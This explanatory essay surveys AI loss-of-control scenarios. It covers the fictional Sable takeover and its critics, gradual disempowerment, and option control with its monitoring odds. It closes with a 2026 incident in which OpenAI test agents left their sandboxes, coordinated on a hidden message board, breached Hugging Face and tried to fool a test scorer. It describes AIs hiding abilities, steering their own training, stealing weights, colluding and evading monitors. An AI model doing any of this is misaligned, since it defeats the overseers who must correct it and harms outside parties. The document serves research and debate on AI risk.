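A company called Galvanic has just trained Sable, which has a lasting memory, reasons in strings of numbers like Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, and performs better the more chips it runs on at once. Galvanic gives it a large set of mathematics problems and runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's companion to a video version of the story, quotes the book's calculation that Sable produces over a trillion of these strings during the run, and that a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think a trillion words.

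Sable ends up with preferences that nobody at Galvanic chose. The company had trained it not to escape, using safeguards that worked on earlier models. But during the run Sable develops so many new ways of thinking that its reasoning becomes something like a new language, and the safeguard meant to raise the alarm doesn't trigger. Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day, based on its answers. While solving some of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants later versions of itself to have, so that the training will reinforce them. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but decides not to because a proof would attract too much attention.

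*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the rest of the scenario. Sable steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody monitors. When intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

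Yudkowsky and Soares don't present this as a forecast. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II* explains that any particular path is unlikely but that many paths lead to the same outcome. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. They also think Galvanic could plausibly get a superintelligence straight away by telling Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

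The video version makes Sable more like current models. Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies, and retrains itself directly. AI in Context made these changes partly to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be enough for a takeover. That may be right, but an AI that reasons in words would be easier to catch.

### The argument behind the story

MIRI's *The Problem*, first published in February 2025, gives a compact version of the argument. It has five main premises:

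1. AI ability does not stop at the human level.
2. Highly capable systems pursue goals.
3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
4. Most goals make resources and self-preservation useful.
5. A much more capable agent wins a conflict with people.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For five premises to have a 90% chance of all being true, each must have about a 98% chance of being true given the ones before it, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.90.

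A lower risk of extinction might still justify drastic action. The post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher Will MacAskill replies that the book makes a much stronger claim. He is right about the book, but a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to look for another plan.

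### Ability and goals

MIRI's favourite evidence that AI can exceed human ability comes from board games. Within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can add chips far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain.

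Go is an unusually easy case, however, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules always determine who won. AI may improve more slowly at skills such as diplomacy, where feedback takes years and is hard to interpret. Collier also points out that AI has spent much longer between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein than Yudkowsky once expected. But neither point suggests that progress will stop at the human level, and AI has now passed that level in enough fields that a general ceiling there looks very unlikely.

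MIRI uses "goal" to mean only that an AI persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but if an opponent blocks one plan, it immediately finds another. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal in this sense. An AI running a large engineering project will meet hundreds of setbacks and will finish only if it keeps returning to its objective after each one.

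A system can pursue a task persistently without pursuing anything beyond it. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, never tries to prevent anyone from unplugging the computer. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, observes as part of a wider safety plan that many useful tasks require only short-term goals, if they require goals at all. MIRI replies that AI companies are deliberately trying to build systems with longer-term goals because customers will pay for them. This is a good reason to expect that somebody will build such a system, but developers can still use less ambitious ones where possible.

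### Why training might produce the wrong goals

A modern AI gets its goals from training rather than having developers write them in, and training can reward a wrong goal as much as the right one, as the coin experiment showed. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproducing but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a reliable guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI's goals might similarly produce the behavior its developers wanted during training, then produce different behavior once it has new abilities and options.

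*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this central step "barely justified". Kraus notes that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Collier adds that today's models learn from human writing and that their motives are usually familiar when they misbehave. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which the book uses as an example of alien behaviour, acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend towards a journalist. Such open hostility has since become very rare.

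MIRI replies that developers can only correct behaviour they can see, and only in situations where the AI has no real chance of seizing power. An AI that intended to betray them would behave well until it could succeed, so its good behaviour would be little evidence that it was safe. The first proper test of their corrections would come when a superintelligence had a real chance to seize power, and people would not survive a failure.

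Collier thinks this depends on a sudden jump in ability that the book hardly defends. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each generation and use AI they have already tested to help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the alignment problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to have useful ideas and reliable enough not to kill anyone.

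Kraus has the stronger argument, because AI doesn't have to solve the whole problem at once. For example, it could find holes in a monitoring system that people could then confirm. An AI's goals also might not have to be right in every respect. In an episode of *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Misalignment remains a serious danger, but the evidence doesn't support anything like 98% confidence in it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book uses parables and analogies where it should have evidence, and their criticism is fairest here.

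### Resources and self-preservation

Bostrom (2012) gave two ideas in this argument their usual names. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a brilliant AI could care about nearly anything. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it will probably do better if it keeps running, keeps its current goal and has more resources. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

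The supplement's *Instrumental Convergence* argues that an AI would prefer fast plans to slow ones because less can go wrong in a week than in a century. For the same reason, it would prefer plans in which nobody else makes important decisions. People would be a problem for it because they use resources and could build a rival superintelligence. MIRI thinks that even if people posed no threat, waste and heat from self-replicating industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

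A million pounds would help with almost any plan, but most people don't rob banks. In Carlsmith's account, an AI similarly weighs its options, and goes rogue when its best way of doing so looks better to it than its best way of cooperating. The comparison depends on how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the necessary steps (such as lying), what happens if it fails, and how satisfied it is with cooperating. Developers who failed to give an AI the right long-term goal might still make it strongly averse to deception.

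MIRI replies that an AI strong enough to win easily would have little reason to cooperate. By some economists' logic, even a superior party can gain by trading with a weaker one, but MIRI points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that humans keep monkeys around even though eliminating them might serve human aims better. Monkeys survive partly because some people care about them, so the example is only reassuring if a misaligned AI would care at least a little about us. It might, but people have cut down monkeys' forests despite human goodwill towards them.

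### Could it win?

At a minimum, MIRI imagines a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. In one week they would do about 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI treats this as 200 years of scientific progress and compares the resulting conflict to a modern army fighting an 11th-century one.

However, thinking is only part of science. MIRI acknowledges that a car that is 100 times faster doesn't let you buy groceries 100 times faster, because you still have to walk around the shop. The same limit can be severe in research. If thinking takes 90% of the time needed to develop a technology and experiments take the other 10%, then making the thinking 10,000 times faster leaves

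0.9/10,000 + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

of the original time. The whole project goes only ten times faster, so a week yields ten weeks of progress instead of 200 years.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to get around this by doing fewer experiments. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because testing is cheap, while space probe designers plan carefully and run simulations because each launch is expensive. Every test would seem slow to a mind that thinks very fast, so it would rely on planning and simulation as the probe designers do. It would also favour microscopic machines or engineered organisms, which can run experiments much faster than anything on a human scale.

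This could help a lot, but in the example above the AI would have to cut experiment time more than a hundredfold to speed up the whole project a thousandfold. The comparison with space probes is also too favorable, because their designers can rely on physics that other people tested long ago. Biology has many more unknowns that simulations can't resolve without new data. Kraus accepts that clever methods could give very large speed-ups, but doubts that self-replicating microscopic factories would be easy to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

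None of this guarantees that people would win. An AI that went unnoticed for five years while doing research ten times faster than everyone else would have a lead of decades. It could also do enormous damage with existing technology. Slow experiments mainly give people time, which they can use only if they know what is happening.

MIRI also argues that a superintelligence could try many takeover plans at once and would need only one to work. Ten independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each plan also had a 10% chance of exposing the AI, the chance of exposure would be 65% too. Sable avoids this problem because everyone misreads the signs. Kraus finds that implausible because the story leaves the world without meaningful AI regulation or serious safety testing even after AI has become this capable. The supplement's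 *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* replies that extra time will help only if people use it to change course.

### Would other AIs hold it back?

Kraus suggests that billions of highly capable AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that many of them might help people stop it. In Sable's story, no other AI is nearly as capable. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, also from the supplement, defends this by comparing AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.02 it explodes. After 100 rounds, 1,000 neutrons would become about 130 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that AI has a similar threshold, and that the first system to cross it will leave slightly weaker ones far behind.

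The comparison shows that a small difference can matter enormously, but it isn't evidence that AI has such a threshold. ChatGPT, their own example, had no equal at first, and competitors later caught up. Sable would have to make its lead permanent before its competitors could do the same. The real race is so close that a developer would need an extraordinary jump to get far enough ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on a single AI winning. Several misaligned AIs could strike a deal, as in both earlier scenarios, and leave nothing for humans. Rival AIs therefore help only if at least some of them side with people, or if they can't cooperate with one another. Kraus argues that alignment wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. This seems right, since a conspiracy among thousands of AIs could fail if a few of them reported it.

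### Option control

Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling what an AI wants and controlling what it can do. He calls the second "option control". It includes containment and attempts to make cooperation more attractive, for example by offering an AI computing power if it admits that its goals are not the ones its developers intended.

The main difficulty is that a superintelligence might use strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise as they happened. Even if people could recognise every bad action, they might not check the right ones. Suppose developers check one action in a thousand at random, and an AI needs only five actions to escape. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. If it needs 1,000 actions, the chance that they check at least one rises to about 63%, but the AI may finish before anyone responds. More computing power for automated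 monitoring would help developers check more actions and respond faster, but it wouldn't enable the monitors to recognise a strategy they didn't understand.

Much of the pessimism about option control comes from the idea that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If so, developers would have to use one superintelligence to guard another, and the two might join forces. Giving the guard enough power to do its job would create a new way for AIs to take over.

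The idea is plausible but could be false in several ways. Many weaker AIs together might match one stronger system, particularly if they had much more computing power. Some defences might be much easier than the attacks they prevent. Carlsmith argues that effective safeguards against a superintelligence probably require superhuman work, but that people could do this work with a combination of more specialised or less agentic systems. Developers could also make collusion harder by limiting communication between the AIs, rephrasing their messages, and planting fake bad actions to see whether the guard reports them. Carlsmith still calls it "an extremely dicey game" to rely on guards that might be working against you.

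He is most optimistic about option control for AIs that are useful but not yet superintelligent. Developers could use these systems to make progress on alignment, and would need a reliable way to control AI motivations before building anything much stronger. This is relevant to Sable, which is far from all-powerful when it first escapes. It has to steal its weights, find computers and get into laboratories before it can improve itself into a superintelligence. Better security at any of those points could stop it, even if nothing could stop it later. The book makes a stronger case that people couldn't defeat a superintelligence than that they couldn't have stopped Sable from becoming one.

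### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

When the book came out, Sable's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis was a sign of how far it had surpassed existing AI. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

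The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is certainly evidence against a ceiling at the human level. But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, whereas Sable could have found a proof alone in a sixteen-hour run. The real proof also came from a field where a computer can check each step quickly and easily. An AI planning a takeover would have to deal with human behaviour and untested biology, where it couldn't find its mistakes that way.

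The proof is very weak evidence about Claude's goals. Sable hid its ability, while Claude helped to produce a result that Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) and many others reported. Claude didn't conceal that particular ability, but AIs may still conceal others, and the news wouldn't cover a proof that a model held back.

More encouragingly for oversight, people can trust the result because they can verify it, even though none of them understands it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alignment researchers would love a similar way to verify that an AI is safe, but nobody can yet write "this AI will never betray us" as a statement that Lean could check.

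### How Sable compares with the other scenarios

Sable begins its escape within a day of its first long run, but its takeover lasts years, much longer than the few months in which people lose control in *AI 2027*. Governments would have time to act if they knew they needed to. If Galvanic had asked Sable to improve itself, as Yudkowsky and Soares think a company might, governments might not have even a few months.

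Sable's aims are strange by-products of training and do not include human welfare, so bargaining with it is pointless once it is strong enough to take whatever it wants. This is a harsher assumption about AI aims than in the CFG scenario, where some of the AIs keep a little empathy.

The scenario assumes that only one developer matters and that it has one AI, Sable, which runs as many instances. Sable doesn't have to negotiate with rivals, and people have no capable AI on their side. The assumption of a single leader is doubtful, but adding more AIs helps only if they don't all want the same kind of future without people.

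Nobody in the scenario interprets the warnings correctly. Sable's unfamiliar way of thinking could have alerted Galvanic, and its cyberattacks do alert intelligence agencies, but the agencies look for human culprits. Real investigators may do better now that OpenAI's agents have shown that an AI can be the intruder. Any plan that depends on Sable causing an obvious AI disaster first would fail, because the disaster it causes looks natural or human-made.

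Sable needs computers, access to laboratories and eventually a new kind of factory. It doesn't need an army of robots at the start, so restricting robot production would come too late. Laboratories that make DNA to order are a better place to intervene. The book's supplement suggests that governments could require all of them to check that they aren't making anything known to be dangerous. These checks could block some attacks even if nobody knew that Sable existed.

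## Gradual disempowerment: control lost without an escape

Agent-4 and Sable both work against the people who built them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever turned against its builders. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. A government that starves its workers soon has little to tax and few soldiers to defend it.

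Once AI can do the work, a government or company loses much less by treating people badly. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to serve people to fade in many small steps, each of which looks sensible at the time, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Gradual disempowerment is the main example of passive loss of control.

### Work, consent and culture

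Most people live on wages, and their spending influences what companies produce. Earlier machines took over some tasks and created others for people, but AI that was better and cheaper at nearly everything would take the new jobs too. Income would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would produce for those owners and for one another. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of a growing economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the relative case, people could be much richer than they are today and still be losing influence.

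States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A general strike would be little threat to a government whose revenue came from data centres, and automated police would not desert. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to states that are funded by oil and need little of their citizens' labour. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia still illustrates the worry, because its citizens can't vote the government out, even though it spends heavily on them. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

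Until recently, culture could spread only through human minds. A belief that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. AI can produce stories, news and companionship without human authors, and can test thousands of versions to see which hold people's attention. Ideas that harm people could then spread, because their survival would no longer depend on healthy, productive believers.

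People often use one of these systems to repair another, as when voters make a government regulate a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all of them will weaken together. Suppose AI replaces most of a country's office workers. The government now gets most of its tax revenue from a few AI companies, so it is reluctant to offend them and hardly regulates the AI companions they sell. People who talk to these companions for hours a day come to see handing decisions to AI as normal. They vote for less regulation, and the companies automate more.

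In this example the trouble starts with jobs, but *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, since that is where people get the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, and researchers still dispute how large that effect is. The feedback could also work in people's favour, because citizens who are rich and well informed can elect a government that keeps them that way. The links between the systems make a joint failure more likely once one of them is failing badly, but they don't show that any of them will fail.

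### Measurable goals and the production web

Two earlier accounts describe parts of the same process. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and a company can measure its profit more easily than how much it helps its customers. He expects AI to make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. The police could end up suppressing complaints to lower the number of reports, and the company could end up manipulating customers to raise its profit.

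For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. But eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct by reasoning about it, so they use AI to make the corrections, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People do get richer for some time, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

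Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) puts more of the blame on competition. In its main story, companies adopt AI that manages staff, and those that don't fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside. The companies replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. They also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and this leaves regulators without records they can follow.

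Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. The web eventually uses up or destroys resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

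Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks automating instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. In the production web, competition to produce more pushes everyone toward the same ending, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI would change little.

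Christiano's story would end well if developers could train AI to pursue what people want instead of what they can measure. Critch's depends on both competition and AI with somewhat wrong goals. Without such goals, it is hard to see why companies would keep expanding production even when this threatened their own shareholders' survival. Kulveit and colleagues explain why governments and public opinion, which normally restrain companies, might fail to do so.

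### A company that has to delegate

A hypothetical freight company has its managers approve every contract that its AI proposes. At first they catch expensive mistakes. As the AI improves, the company finds that it loses money, on average, when a manager overrules the AI, so managers review only the largest contracts. Its rivals have stopped reviewing contracts. They answer customers in seconds and grow by 15% a year, while the company grows by 5%. If the company starts with 10% of the market, its share falls to 4.3% after ten years and 1.8% after twenty.

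The board can drop the reviews, or keep them and see the company become irrelevant. Either way, people approve almost no freight contracts. Nobody has been careless, and the AI has done what the company asked. But after twenty years, nobody at the company may understand the business well enough to ask for anything other than profitable contracts.

The result depends heavily on how much keeping people involved slows the company's growth. If reviews reduced growth only from 15% to 14%, the company would still have 8.5% of the market after twenty years. A law that made every freight company review its contracts would remove the disadvantage, unless customers could go to companies abroad. In Critch's version with automated banks, some countries attract business with looser rules, and the others have to loosen theirs or fall behind.

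Individuals may face similar pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, considers human-AI teams in which the person has a distorted picture of reality or makes judgements that aren't really their own. If such teams still outcompete people who work without AI, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting human values.

### Would people notice and stop it?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubts that everyone could lose power in this way if AI reliably did what its users wanted. Presidents and company heads could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where their policies were leading. A handful of countries and companies would control the most capable AI, so few people would need to reach an agreement, and all of them would want to avoid losing power. Davidson thinks everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth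 as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AIs would be working on alignment, and they would probably either solve it or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. If they sabotaged it, the danger would be much closer to the scenario in *AI 2027* than to a gradual decline.

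But good advice may not be enough. Each country in an arms race could have an excellent adviser who correctly warns that stopping alone would be dangerous. AI might help them reach a deal, but it could also help them find new ways to threaten each other. People might also prefer not to hear the truth. Davidson describes a version of the scenario in which most customers choose AI that plays down the risks, because they feel better about using it. Those who want honest AI tend to use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

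He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but this is true only while a response is still possible. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that once people have delegated their work to roughly 100 billion AI "employees", they can't simply take it back, because they have no other way to get it done and the AIs are powerful enough to stop them. Before that point, the economy is booming and there is no obvious emergency.

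Davidson is probably right that truthful, obedient AI would protect the people at the very top. His case for waiting is weaker, because the best time to prevent the problem is early on, when it is hardest to convince people that it exists.

### Do voters, owners and the law keep their power?

People who own shares don't need wages. Davidson points out that if AIs can't own anything, all the income they generate goes to human owners, and even if AIs could own things, a government could tax their income heavily. Competition also erodes owners' relative wealth more slowly than one might expect. Suppose AI-run businesses reinvest all their profits, while a human owner with the same rate of return spends 5% of her profits. When the businesses have grown 10,000-fold, her wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300. Her wealth relative to theirs is still 63% of what it was at the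 start.

Most people own little, though, so this protects only a minority. Even owners depend on a government that respects their property. Today a worker who loses all their savings can usually earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may be ruined. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on companies run by AI, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could spread the gains through tax credits or a universal basic income. A human owner who disliked what an AI was doing with their company could also take out the company's assets as dividends and close it.

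These powers are real only as long as the institutions behind them respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that people will keep their votes and formal authority while automated processes make the decisions. Formal authority can outlast real power, as it did for British monarchs, who still formally approve every law but haven't had a real choice about it for centuries. But they didn't lose their power through gradual drift alone, since Charles I fought Parliament to keep his and was executed.

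People may fight for their power too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies produce protest movements and political backlash, and the expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheaval before it arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline. However, people will have the most bargaining power while the economy still needs them, so a later backlash might fail.

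If owners and officials keep their power and everyone else loses it, the result is an extreme concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity. If AI is obedient, concentration is the more likely of the two.

### Formal models

Several papers from 2026 express parts of the argument mathematically. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that compete for people's cooperation. This competition can give people the full value of their cooperation, but that value falls to zero when AIs stop needing people, no matter how many AIs are competing. The problem remains even if several AIs care about people, because each benefits when another helps people, and an AI gives nothing until every AI that cares more has given all it has.

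*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models whether natural selection would preserve people who can manage without AI. In the model, these people have slightly fewer children in normal times than people who depend on AI, but only they reproduce when AI fails. If independence reduces the number of children by 2%, and half the population starts out independent, the independent share falls to about 27% after 50 generations without a failure. The model mainly shows that selection can preserve some independence but still leave too little for people to control AI. Fifty human generations take over a thousand years, so the result is more worrying as an analogy for companies, which can form and fail within a decade.

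*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses another model to suggest that healthy profits can hide the damage. In the model, a controller that serves several firms can divert AI away from useful work, which lowers wages and saves the firms money. A controller that serves a larger share of firms takes more of those savings into account. If it therefore diverts more AI, output and human welfare fall.

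*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures what happens to one person with an AI adviser:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the adviser

The index is the difference between what a person could have achieved alone and what they can now expect, both measured against their original goals. Someone who alone could have achieved 10 units of what they wanted, but can now expect only 7, has a disempowerment of 3. The model leaves out advisers that change what people want, although this influence is the main danger in the cultural part of the argument.

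These models show which assumptions produce the bad outcome, but not whether those assumptions are true. The most important one, that AIs will stop needing people, is about technology and can't be tested with an economic model.

### Is this loss of control or loss of influence?

The AI in the freight example obeys the company, so it isn't operating outside anyone's control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. But people as a whole have less influence over how freight works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate decisions all the time and can still change the goals or the rules. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their practical influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it.

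The production web meets that test when governments find they could shut it down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. At that point it also meets the condition that regaining control would require extreme sacrifices. Loss of influence can therefore turn into loss of control even if the AIs' behavior doesn't change.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and over what. A few rulers with obedient AI could fully control a country whose citizens had lost all control over their own lives. It would make little difference to those citizens whether an AI or a president had the final say.

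### What might prevent it

In this scenario, companies and governments put AI in charge on purpose, and it gains influence by doing the work they give it. Confinement does nothing to prevent this, because no AI is trying to escape. Circuit-breakers meant for accidental loss of control would not help much either, since there is no particular moment at which they should trip.

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking the share of income that goes to human labour. They also suggest limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue. They want to strengthen people's influence through faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. Most of these measures put whoever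 adopts them at a disadvantage, so they would need broad international agreement. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution, and call for research into how to align whole societies rather than single AI systems.

The case for acting early is strongest for taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that legislators pass a tax on AI use before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Critch would reduce the competitive pressure itself but leaves open how much competition is tolerable.

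Davidson warns that keeping people in charge of every decision could be a serious mistake if aligned AI were wiser and less selfish than they are. This is a fair objection to some forms of mandatory oversight. The freight company doesn't need a manager to approve each contract, but it needs someone who can change the AI's goals and tell whether the change worked. Laws that protect this ability would cost less than laws that preserve human jobs, and would be easier to maintain under competitive pressure.

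### How it compares with the takeover scenarios

Gradual disempowerment could take years or decades and doesn't require a fast takeoff. Governments would have time to negotiate a treaty, but no deadline forcing them to sign it. A fast takeoff would speed up the process and make it harder to distinguish from a takeover.

The AIs in this scenario pursue what companies, governments and customers ask for, or something close to it. They don't need a shared aim or any wish for power. Slight misalignment makes the scenario much more plausible, because everyone's AI advisers are then useful but not quite honest.

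Gradual disempowerment involves many AIs and developers, and adding more could make it worse by increasing competition. Relying on rival AIs to protect people from a system like Sable could therefore add to the problem. A monopoly would relieve the competitive pressure but give one company enormous power.

Gradual disempowerment has many warning signs, such as a falling share of income from work or officials who can't explain their own decisions. None is unmistakable, and people may be getting richer the whole time, so a plan that waits for a disaster before acting would fail here too.

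The AIs need no secret factories or stolen laboratories, because people build whatever the AIs need as an ordinary investment. But the AIs still depend on people for physical work. Until robots can maintain power stations and grow food, people can withhold that work, and slower progress in robotics would give them more time to do so.

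## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026: agents leave their test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 700 agents took part. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to pass a hacking test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

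Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's account after spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how dangerous its models could be, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to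 release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards on.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The unauthorised messages began during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in a software service that many agents shared, asking the others to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not understand their significance.

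On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator access to the shared service, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it. Engineers then discovered how much access the agents had, rebuilt the service and wiped the messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

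The agents were sending messages again within about a day. Late on 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help, and that post became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The intrusion into Hugging Face began early on 11 July. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR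 could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July and led to a full investigation. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same attacker. OpenAI disclosed its role the following day. It first described the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

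### Cheating on a test they had already beaten

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board.

Within four hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include it and they could have received full marks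 by submitting their flags.

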